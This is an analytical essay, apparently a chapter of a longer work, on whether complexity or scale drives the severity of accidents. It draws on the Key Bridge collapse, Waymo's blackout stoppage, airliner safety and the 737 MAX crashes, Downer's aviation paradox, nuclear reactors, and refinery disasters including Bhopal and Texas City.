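Damage to the ship came to a little over $18 million. In June 2026 Maryland officials were holding to an estimate of about $5.2 billion to replace the bridge, according to WTOP's *Maryland transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026). They had based their first estimate, $1.7 billion, on the 1970s bridge before any design work was done. The state has since parted with its contractor, whose price was reportedly as high as $9 billion.

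The replacement cost somewhat overstates the loss, because the bridge was 47 years old and the new one will stand higher above the water and leave a wider gap for ships.

The cost of lost trade is harder to estimate. The collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge halted shipping at the port, and the main channel fully reopened within 11 weeks, according to Higgins (2025). MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge* reports that the US Justice Department puts the damage at $5 billion or more, and that the ship's owner and operator settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion. The state's claim combined the bridge, environmental harm, lost revenue and wider economic losses, so the cost of lost trade can't be separated out from the settlement.

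Drivers also have to take detours. About 34,000 vehicles a day used the bridge. At that rate, drivers will have made roughly 80 million detours by the time the new one opens, which the state expects in late 2030.

### Complexity or mass?

The Dali had also lost power twice in port the day before. The second blackout in port and the second one under way both happened because the flushing pump did not restart. In port, the crew restored power and went on preparing to leave. The ship was equally complex and almost equally heavy on both days, but the blackouts under way cost billions because it was moving toward a bridge.

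An earlier accident at the same bridge gives a rough idea of how much the ship's mass mattered. In 1980 the Blue Nagoya, a container ship with about a tenth of the Dali's displacement, lost its steering some 600 yards away and hit the same pier. A fender of timber and hollow concrete around the pier stopped it. The collision destroyed the fender but did only minor damage to the pier. Workers rebuilt the fender to the original design, so the pier had the same type of protection when the Dali hit it. At the same speed, the Dali would have carried about ten times as much energy as the Blue Nagoya, but the two ships may have been travelling at different speeds.

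Much simpler vessels have also brought down bridges. In 2002, barges pushed by a towing vessel hit the Interstate 40 bridge in Oklahoma, and 14 people died, more than twice as many as in Baltimore. Drivers kept going over the edge until someone stopped the traffic. In Baltimore, about a minute after the ship first lost power, its pilot called for the bridge to be closed. Police had cleared it of traffic 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the road workers. The death tolls depended heavily on who was on the bridge and who was warned.

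Besides its fender, the Baltimore pier had four dolphins, concrete-filled steel cylinders standing in the water that were meant to stop or deflect stray ships. The Dali reached the pier without touching any of them. After the accident, the NTSB calculated that the bridge had a 0.29% chance per year of collapsing because of a ship, or about once in 340 years. That is almost 30 times the limit that the association of state highway officials recommends for critical bridges. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never made this calculation and was not legally required to.

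CBS News reports that the authority blames the ship alone. That is hard to accept as an explanation of how severe the accident was, because the NTSB named the lack of better protection as a contributing cause. Such protection can cost far less than a new bridge. Eight large dolphins for the Delaware Memorial Bridge cost about $90 million to $100 million, roughly 2 percent of the estimate for replacing the Key Bridge. The NTSB cautions that costs at one bridge do not carry over directly to another, but the difference is very large.

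The loss required both a blackout and a heavy ship near a weak pier, so it makes little sense to assign, say, 20 percent of the cost to complexity and 80 percent to mass. Complexity helps to explain why a loose wire could disable the ship. Once the ship was adrift, the damage depended on its mass, its speed and the strength of the pier.

A ship as large as the Dali needs complicated machinery, but a vessel can be simple and still heavy enough to destroy a bridge, as the barges were.

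Machinery failures also cause few of the collisions between ships and bridges. The NTSB reviewed 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going vessels from 2002 to 2023, and only 15 of the reports cited a loss of power or propulsion and three cited steering problems. Misjudged clearance (77) and manoeuvring (69) were much more common, although 79 reports gave no cause.

### A fleet that stops together

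A robotaxi has about the same mass and number of seats as an ordinary car, so one robotaxi crash should do about as much harm as any other car crash. But the cars in a fleet run the same software and rely on the same support staff, so one fault or overload can affect many of them at once, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world in 2024.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a failure of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit about a third of the city and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. According to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested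 checks at once that responses were delayed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks.

Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked main roads during the blackout. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes a fleet of "hundreds", so at most hundreds stalled. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had announced shortly after 7 p.m. on the Saturday that it was suspending its service, and said on Sunday afternoon that the fleet was back on the roads (Mission Local, 2025).

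A small overload can cause a long delay. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute, and after half an hour 60 cars are waiting. A car that requests help then waits six minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. These numbers are invented, but they show how cars can fail together even if each can handle a dark signal nearly every time.

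Complexity only partly caused the jam. The cars requested help because their software could not always resolve an unusual situation alone. But ordinary taxis would have jammed in much the same way if their drivers had to phone one small office before crossing a dark junction, because the shared office would turn separate cars into one system, however simple the cars were.

The stoppage also shows the limits of stopping as a safety measure. A single robotaxi that stops when it is unsure usually protects its passengers, but many stopping at once can block a city's roads.

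### Stoppages, crashes and crash rates

The San Francisco stoppage did little direct harm. The reported harm was traffic congestion and, according to at least one city official, obstructed emergency vehicles. By comparison, the average police-reported crash in the United States injured 0.39 people in 2024. An ordinary fatal crash is worse than the stoppage in deaths and injuries, though the stoppage affected far more vehicles.

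The same failure could do much more harm in an emergency. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, given how they responded to a blackout. As with the Dali, the harm would depend largely on what was happening around the vehicles when they failed.

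Crash rates per mile, the usual way to compare robotaxis with human drivers, can miss such failures. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year. At the 2024 US average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce about 0.6 deaths over that distance. If robotaxis halve the rate, they save about 0.3 lives a year. If a faulty software update then causes one car in a hundred to have a fatal crash before the company can stop the fleet, about 11 people die, at 1.08 deaths per fatal crash. That is about as many people as the fleet would save in 36 years.

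A fleet of a million cars saves about 300 lives a year, but the same fault kills about 10,800 people. It still takes 36 years of savings to make up for one such fault, so the larger fleet is no worse in expected loss per mile. However, a single fault now kills a thousand times as many people, although no car has become more complex.

A good crash rate would not reveal this danger in advance. If such a fault occurred at random, once in 36 years on average, a company would have an 87 percent chance of getting through its first five years without one. Driving more miles would help less than it seems to, because cars running the same software do not test it independently. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings are good evidence that a car can usually handle a dark traffic signal, but they could not show that the support staff would keep up when many cars requested help at once.

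Shared software also makes repairs faster. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, which nobody could do for a city's human drivers. But an update can carry a new fault to every car just as quickly. A company can reduce that risk by updating a few cars first, as long as the fault appears before the rest of the fleet gets the update. A fault that appears only in a citywide blackout could easily pass that test.

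## Passenger aviation

Many airliners share one design, as robotaxis do, and each airliner is far more complex than a car. Flying became much safer as aircraft gained computers, sensors and automatic controls, which suggests that complexity by itself does not increase losses. *Airline safety* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures passenger deaths per boarding. According to *Study*, an MIT News article about the paper, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, which halved it roughly every decade.

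Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Collision-avoidance systems make an aircraft more complex, so added complexity probably saved lives in this case. Safety also depends heavily on how countries run their aviation. Most of the world's large airliners come from two manufacturers, yet in 2018–2022 the death rate per boarding in the countries with the weakest records was 36.5 times the rate in the safest group.

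These figures are strong evidence against the claims that complex systems fail more often and that they cause more loss per unit of service. They are weaker evidence about the severity of each failure, because aircraft size cancels out of the death rate per boarding. If every aircraft were twice as large and crashed just as often per flight, each crash would kill twice as many people, but each flight would also have twice as many boardings, so the rate would stay the same. The figures also include deliberate attacks, which are misuse rather than failures.

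### Deaths per crash

The International Air Transport Association counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. More than 77 percent of them died in two crashes: 241 on Air India flight 171 and 64 on PSA Airlines flight 5342, which collided with a helicopter in Washington.

This gives an average of 49 deaths per fatal accident, or about eight per accident of any kind. The six smaller fatal accidents killed an average of about 15 people. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) adds 35 deaths on the ground or in other aircraft, 19 of them from the Air India crash, which raises the average to 54 per fatal accident.

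The average number of deaths per fatal accident changes a lot from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare. It was 72 in 2023, when there was only one fatal accident, and 35 in 2024. It was about 33 over 2021–2025 and about 30 over 2016–2025. These figures show no clear rise in severity, but one crash of a full wide-body airliner can change any of them.

The number of seats on an aircraft limits the deaths in most crashes. A crash can kill more people than the aircraft carries if the aircraft hits a building or another aircraft, but this is rare. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, and 583 people died. Airliners have become much more complex since then, but no accident has killed as many people.

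IATA's figures also allow a rough check on whether larger aircraft have deadlier accidents, because they separate jets from turboprops, which have propellers and are usually smaller. Four fatal accidents in 2025 involved jets and four involved turboprops. Both of the worst crashes involved jets, so jets averaged at least 76 deaths per fatal accident and turboprops at most 22.

The comparison reverses for the share of people on board who die. IATA calculates a "fatality risk", which adds up these shares across all accidents and divides the total by the number of flights. An accident that kills everyone counts as one, and an accident that kills a quarter of the people on board counts as 0.25. Dividing the fatality risk by the accident rate gives the average share killed per accident:

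| 2021–2025 | Accidents per million flights | Fatality risk per million flights | Average share killed per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.98 | 0.04 | about 4% |
| Turboprops | 3.70 | 0.77 | about 21% |

In 2025, people in jet accidents were more likely to survive than people in turboprop accidents, even though a fatal jet crash killed more people. Size explains the higher death toll better than complexity does, since jets carry more people. However, the comparison is not a fair test of either explanation, because turboprops fly more often for airlines outside IATA's safety audit, which have more accidents, and the figures do not separate fly-by-wire aircraft from mechanically controlled ones. The figures also omit aircraft sizes, so they cannot show whether crashes have become worse over the decades because aircraft have grown.

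Accidents have become less likely to kill anyone. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) reports that 35 percent of commercial jet accidents between 1959 and 2008 were fatal, compared with 13 percent between 2009 and 2018. Part of the fall may come from recording more minor accidents. IATA, for example, counts any accident with more than $1 million in damage and has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so less serious accidents now qualify. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the number of fatal accidents also dropped, from about 12 a year to about five. If the number of non-fatal accidents had stayed the same, that drop alone would have reduced the fatal share to about 20 percent.

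The harm a failure causes also depends on the surroundings, as it did with the Dali. Something as simple as a wall at the end of a runway can determine how many people die. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, says that rigid obstacles near runways made several accidents in 2025 more severe and probably turned some survivable ones into fatal ones.

### One sensor and two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a shared design can make a failure far more damaging than a single crash. The FAA certified the first model in 2017. It was the 12th derivative of an aircraft the agency had first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

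The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An aircraft can stall, or lose lift, if its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. When a sensor showed that this angle, known as the angle of attack, was too high, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down.

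MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could do so repeatedly until the pilots switched off the related system. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that the failure of a single sensor had triggered MCAS in both cases.

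Slow diagnosis by the pilots contributed to the Lion Air crash. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the crew did not understand their interactions with the aircraft or know how to resolve them. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the investigators found that its assumptions about pilots were inconsistent with that classification.

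Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing had identified the danger and warned airlines that false angle-of-attack data could cause the MAX to pitch nose-down. A Boeing vice president promised a redesign in about six weeks, but the MAX stayed in service and the redesign was still unfinished more than four months later, when the Ethiopian flight crashed and everyone on board died.

The number of seats on an aircraft limits the deaths on board in each crash, but not the total from a design fault that causes several crashes. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 and 157 people, count as a single failure with 346 deaths if the failure is defined as the faulty design. Counting each crash separately is the usual practice and makes aircraft easier to compare, but it splits up the harm from a common cause.

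### What the grounding cost

In March 2019 governments grounded the MAX around the world. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, about 20 months later. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* breaks down the roughly $20 billion that Boeing said the grounding had cost it by then:

- $8.6 billion to compensate customers whose aircraft could not fly
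- $5 billion in unusual production costs
- $6.3 billion in higher costs for the 737 MAX programme

These costs are indirect, because they followed from the grounding, although the article calls them "direct costs". A rough estimate of the direct cost is $2.2 billion. The 346 deaths come to about $2.1 billion at $6 million each, the value that Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, and the two aircraft add $110 million at the typical selling price of $55 million each. Boeing's grounding costs were about nine times as large.

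Boeing's losses differ from society's because some of its lost orders went to competitors, and airlines and passengers had costs that Boeing did not repay. The pandemic also makes the lost sales hard to attribute. Airlines could cancel MAX orders without a fee because of the grounding, and many did when demand for air travel collapsed in 2020. An industry expert told the newspaper that discounts to win back buyers might cost about another $25 billion, but part of that would be due to the pandemic.

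The cost was so high because every MAX had the same software. When a design fault causes a crash, regulators have reason to ground every aircraft of that type. The others can usually keep flying if the cause was one crew's mistake or one damaged part.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) recounts that regulators also grounded every Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for over a year after one crashed near Paris in 2000. Only 14 Concordes entered service, while Boeing built about 450 MAX aircraft during the MAX grounding alone and could not deliver any of them. Concorde was complex too, but grounding it could not have affected nearly as many flights or customers, so the number of aircraft explains the difference much better than complexity does.

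### Complexity or a poor choice?

Some evidence suggests that complexity helped cause the crashes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air accident, and one investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, told reporters that the factors were connected and that the crash might not have happened if any one had been absent (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). The House committee's staff concluded that no single failure or technical mistake explained the two crashes. A sensor, a piece of software, a training policy and an assumption about reaction times combined to overwhelm the crews, which resembles the interactions Perrow describes.

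However, Boeing could have easily avoided the worst of these interactions. The aircraft already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, but MCAS did not use it as a check. After the crashes, according to World of Aviation, Boeing redesigned the software to compare both sensors. This change made the system slightly more complex but safer, so added complexity does not always increase danger.

The House report also describes production pressure, a lack of openness at Boeing and very weak FAA oversight. According to its chapter on MCAS, pilots did not know about the software and Boeing had removed references to it. A crew can hardly diagnose even a simple system that nobody has told them about.

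A poor design choice is the better explanation for the crashes, although complexity probably made the choice easier to overlook. In a less integrated aircraft, a false reading from one sensor could mislead a pilot but not move the tail. The severity had causes other than these two. A high-speed dive would probably have killed everyone on board whatever had started it, and the cost of the grounding depended on how many aircraft shared the fault.

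### Why tests cannot prove extreme reliability

The MAX crashes stand out because design faults so rarely cause airliners to crash. John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues that this record should surprise people more than it does. He begins by noting that the public expects regulators to know an airliner is safe before it carries passengers, so regulators can't rely on counting crashes afterward.

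Each safety-critical system on an airliner has to run for an average of more than a billion flight-hours before it fails. A direct test of this would have to run without a failure for over 114,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Engineers therefore test the parts for shorter periods and estimate the reliability of the whole system from its redundancy. These estimates rely on assumptions about how independently the redundant parts fail.

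The tests also have to resemble real use in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure that they do. To check whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers use a cannon to fire freshly killed birds into it, since thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still dispute which birds to use, how many, and how fast they should travel. Small differences like these, which rarely matter for ordinary products, matter a great deal when the claim is that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours.

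In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes the difficulty of increasing reliability as a "march of nines". In his example, a system that works 99.99 percent of the time fails about once in 10,000 hours. To reach 99.999 percent, engineers must also anticipate the conditions that arise only once in 100,000 hours. Each further nine requires them to foresee events ten times as rare, and eventually there will be an important condition that nobody thought to test.

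By this reasoning, engineers should not be able to build or certify airliners that are as reliable as regulators require. Yet they do, and their predictions have mostly been right. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

### How airliners became reliable

Downer's solution is that the industry does not really rely on tests and calculations to know that a new airliner is safe. It relies on the record of earlier ones. He identifies three conditions that make this possible:

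1. **Long service.** Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare faults eventually appear. If the 38.7 million flights in 2025 lasted two hours on average, airliners would need only about 13 years at that rate to fly a billion hours.
2. **Studied crashes.** Investigators may search the ocean floor for years to find the cause of an accident, and designers then change the aircraft. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners now have rounded windows.
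3. **Slow design change.** Lessons about a particular joint or window are useful only if later aircraft have similar ones. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before they adopted them in airliners.

The three conditions depend on one another. Long service reveals faults, investigation explains them, and slow change keeps the explanations useful. If the changes in a new model are small, regulators can then predict that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. Downer compares this to judging an infantry rifle by how often similar rifles have jammed.

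Concorde did not meet these conditions. It flew at more than twice the speed of ordinary airliners and needed different wings, landing gear and alloys. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million. Its one fatal crash amounts to a rate of 20 per million flights, and Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

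### Why reactors are different

Nuclear regulators use calculations similar to those in aviation, but Downer thinks reactors lack the conditions that made aviation's predictions accurate. He therefore rejects the argument, which people sometimes make, that if engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe reactors.

There are too few commercial nuclear reactors for their operating record to demonstrate an average of a billion hours between failures. With the usual 95 percent confidence, that would take about three billion hours without a failure. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated only about 190 million hours, roughly a sixteenth of the time needed.

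Reactors also differ more from one another than airliners do. They use several basic designs, each has gone through different generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local hazards such as earthquakes and floods, so one plant's record is weaker evidence of another's safety. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the accidents had little relevance to plants elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, those experts cannot cite years of safe operation at some plants as evidence that others are safe.

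He concludes that nobody can know the probability of a meltdown as precisely as official calculations suggest, and that reactors are probably less reliable than those calculations predict. Overconfidence about reliability can also make a meltdown worse, because officials who treat one as too improbable to consider have little reason to study its effects, plan evacuations or avoid building several reactors on one site.

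### Objections to Downer's argument

Downer argues convincingly that doubts about tests matter in practice for technologies that need extreme reliability. Working "most of the time" is good enough for a phone, but an airliner that worked 99.99 percent of the time would crash constantly. Downer is responding to some historians of engineering who think these doubts matter little in practice, citing Walter Vincenti, who argued that engineers care more about what is useful than about what is true, and Edward Constant, who observed that most technology works most of the time.

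A more serious difficulty is that "slow design change" is open to interpretation. Over the decades in which flying became 39 times safer, airliners gained fly-by-wire controls, composite structures and a lot of software. Downer notes that, according to Slayton and Spinardi, many aviation engineers consider the change to composites radical. He considers it conservative because military aircraft had used them first. If people can call an innovation slow when it succeeds and radical when it fails, the theory is as hard to refute as Perrow's, and a fair test would likewise require people to rate designs without knowing their accident records.

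The MAX is an awkward case for the same reason. It was a modest update of a 50-year-old design with an extensive service record, yet two crashed within two years of the model entering service. Downer attributes the crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings" and to a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He sees another sign of that decline in the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. He adds that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never define exactly what counts as light. This defence is reasonable, but it means his three conditions are not enough. Familiarity may even have made MCAS more dangerous by making an important change look like a small one.

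The evidence from Concorde is also limited. If its true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would still have been about 5 percent. Concorde was therefore probably less safe than other airliners, but one crash is too little evidence to tell how much less. Downer also mentions that Concorde had several engines in a single housing, which regulations forbid on other airliners, and that this contributed to the accident. In that respect, the crash involved a danger that regulators already knew about, rather than one that only long service could have revealed.

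Reactor operators can also learn without waiting for meltdowns. They report thousands of smaller events, and pumps, valves and generators have much longer records than any reactor design. Downer has written, in a book review published by the London School of Economics, that reactor control rooms could make better use of near misses, as aviation does. He accepts that reactor builders learn some general lessons, such as not putting all the backup generators underground. But he argues that aviation's lessons often concern very specific details in unusual conditions, and that such lessons do not transfer well between different reactors. The small number of meltdowns makes it hard to measure how much this limits learning.

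Downer's argument applies most strongly when safety depends on almost never failing. Dulac and colleagues' point about limiting the effects of a failure applies here too. Like a car, a reactor that could release very little radioactive material would not need to run for a billion hours without a failure. Downer's proposal to study the effects of accidents as well as their probability is consistent with this.

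Aviation's success may also have depended on the limited harm done by each crash, a condition his list omits. In 1968–1977 flying was about 39 times as dangerous per boarding as it is now, but passengers kept flying while the industry learned from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. If a single crash had cost as much as Fukushima, few governments would have let the industry keep learning that way.

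## Chemical plants and refineries

Deaths in a chemical plant accident are not limited to the people on site, because gas can spread to everyone who lives nearby. Yet Perrow judged in *Normal Accidents* that petrochemical plants had so far added very little to human suffering, pollution aside. The deadliest accident he listed, an explosion at an I.G. Farben plant in Germany in 1921, killed 550 people. Some people in the industry were still worried, because plants were becoming larger, more complex and closer to towns.

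Perrow illustrates interactive complexity with the startup of a reformer, a furnace-like unit. Operators had to reduce its fuel pressure, and they judged the reduction by the temperature of the gas leaving the unit. Engineers learned only after an accident that surplus fuel could pass through unburned without changing that temperature, so the operators could easily misjudge the pressure. However, Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal* that the chemical-plant accidents he classes as system accidents were not catastrophic, although people died.

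### Wolf's refinery studies

Few researchers had tested Perrow's theory when *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* was published in 2001. The industry's secrecy may be one reason. Perrow could not get a refinery to show him around and eventually joined a visit by a group of Stanford engineering students.

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University tested the theory on refineries in the United States. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, explains how Wolf turned its concepts into numbers. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes. At each connection, or node, operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each parameter can be in a certain number of states, and Wolf multiplied these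 numbers together:

C = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × … × Q_N

Here Q₁ is the number of possible states of the first parameter, N is the number of parameters in the whole refinery, and C is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. If every parameter can be low, normal or high, a refinery with two nodes and three parameters at each has 3⁶ = 729 possible states. A third such node raises the number to 3⁹ = 19,683.

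Wolf rated coupling by type of process, classing continuous processes as tightly coupled, because their steps follow a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as more loosely coupled. Sammarco considers this classification too coarse.

In a sample of 36 refineries from 1992 to 1997, those with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. Sammarco describes this sample, which Wolf used in his doctoral dissertation. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 refineries over 1993–1997 and also examined the resources available to each. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and the number of accidental releases (p = 0.01), though a significant effect can still be small.

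Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. A refinery that cannot afford spare staff or time for repairs has less slack than a richer one with the same equipment. If he is right, coupling can differ a lot between two plants in the same industry, as Leveson and colleagues argued in criticizing Perrow's chart.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, also based on 70 refineries, controls for complexity and coupling and reports that resources were related to injury rates as well. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either releases or injuries. Refineries with poor records may have had to spend more, so this doesn't show that the spending was useless.

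### What a count of releases can show

Wolf's index rises with the size of a refinery, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a company builds two identical, unconnected refineries and counts them as one. The number of releases doubles because there is twice as much equipment to leak, and the index goes from C to C². The combined site looks more complex and less reliable than either refinery alone, even though neither has become harder to understand.

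The effect of complexity is also hard to separate from the effect of age. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins on a study of US refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest, because their owners had kept adding and modifying processes. Old equipment may leak more whether or not it is complex. A convincing test would have to adjust for both size and age, as El Emam and colleagues had to adjust for the size of software classes.

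The number of states a plant could be in is also a poor guide to how well its operators understand it. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tested the link between complexity and understanding with a simulated lighting system. In the test, 32 people used simpler and more complex versions and then answered a questionnaire. They found the more complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, although only five of his 15 measures of structure correlated with their answers. This gives some support to the idea that complexity slows diagnosis, but opinions about a lighting system are weak evidence about a refinery emergency. Sammarco knew of no attempt other than Wolf's to turn Perrow's theory into measurements.

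Even with a perfect index, Wolf's result would not show whether complex refineries have more severe releases, because a count of releases measures only frequency. A small leak and a release that destroys half the plant each add one to the count. Suppose a complex refinery has 20 releases a year and a simple one has five, and that one release in 1,000 is a disaster at both. The complex refinery then has a disaster every 50 years on average and the simple one every 200 years. The complex refinery's expected loss is four times as high even though its releases are no more severe.

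To learn about severity, researchers would need data on the loss per accident at refineries with similar hazards. Global accident counts are not enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observes in a draft that the oil and gas industry has by far the largest number of severe chemical accidents in the world, despite decades of investment in technology. The industry's enormous size partly explains that number.

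### Bhopal

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant on the outskirts of Bhopal, India. JPT's *Bhopal*, by a former Union Carbide employee, traces the leak to a reaction in tank E-610. Water had got in and reacted with the chemical, and the heat drove the gas out. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to cool the tank, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

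According to one review of Perrow's book, dozens of residents were dead or dying within minutes, and thousands more died in the following days. Perrow puts the death toll at 4,000 to 10,000. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the toll of the 1921 explosion.

A later review of Perrow's book claimed that Bhopal bore out his warnings about complexity and tight coupling "perfectly", but Perrow did not count it as a system accident, because ["large mistakes were made by designers, management, and workers"]. In *Complexity and catastrophe*, Höpfl and Matilal also discuss Bhopal in terms of complexity and coupling, and point out that catastrophes rarely have a single cause and often have long histories. That is true of Bhopal, but an accident can have many causes without those causes interacting in unforeseeable ways.

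There is some evidence that Union Carbide foresaw the danger. *Rethinking Bhopal*, published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a group that campaigns for the victims, reports that the company built the Bhopal plant from the blueprints of a unit in West Virginia. A safety survey of that unit, which reached management on 11 September 1984, warned of a possible runaway reaction. The Bhopal tank leaked less than 12 weeks later.

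The West Virginia operation also suggests that the design explains little of the Bhopal death toll. Union Carbide made about 20,000 tonnes of methyl isocyanate in the United States in 1980, while the Bhopal plant never made more than about 1,000 tonnes a year and was running at barely half its capacity by 1984. The West Virginia plant later had its own toxic release, and hospitals treated about 100 people. Perrow attributes the milder outcome to the smaller amount of gas, its somewhat lower toxicity and the small number of people outdoors.

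According to Perrow, hundreds of plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, yet it happened only once. He cites a US government calculation that 17 US releases over 20 years had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because the other conditions were missing. Luck also limited the deaths at Flixborough in England, where an explosion in 1974 devastated a chemical plant and part of the nearby town. It was a Saturday, so few workers were at the plant and most townspeople were out shopping.

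Such luck can hide a danger. Suppose that a large toxic release kills thousands only if the wind blows towards homes, people are in them, nobody warns them and the emergency response is poor. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, an average of one release in 16 will be a catastrophe. The chance that 17 releases will cause no catastrophe is still about one in three. The American record is therefore weak evidence that those plants were safe.

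### Texas City

Complexity seems at first to explain more about the explosion on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which was the third largest in the United States and had 29 oil-refining units. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes the sequence of events.

While restarting a unit after a month of maintenance, workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot range near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A backup alarm failed to sound. When the liquid reached the top and ran into a pipe, the pressure rose and relief valves opened for six minutes. The valves sent the liquid to a drum that was too small to hold it, and it shot out of a stack. The liquid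 evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports an investigator's calculation that about 7,600 gallons were released, only about 5 percent of what the tower could hold.

Slow diagnosis made this accident worse, because every extra minute of pumping added liquid. But the interaction was simple, since a tower with liquid flowing in and none flowing out will eventually overflow. The operators did not notice the imbalance because their instruments were faulty and the control display did not make it clear. Workers had reported problems with the level indicator, but the start-up went ahead.

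The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames organisational failures at every level of BP. Both BP and Amoco, which owned the refinery before it, had cut costs while equipment was in disrepair. BP set targets for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The same stack had produced eight serious releases in earlier years, and neither company investigated them. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. These failures fit Wolf's finding about resources better than Perrow's idea of a system accident.

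BP was also reassured by the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries, which the board calls a misleading indicator of the danger of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect frequent, minor accidents, so they can improve while the risk of a disaster grows. All 15 people who died were contractors. Perrow had warned a few years earlier that contractors did the riskiest work during maintenance periods and that the industry's safety statistics left out their deaths.

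### What determined the death tolls

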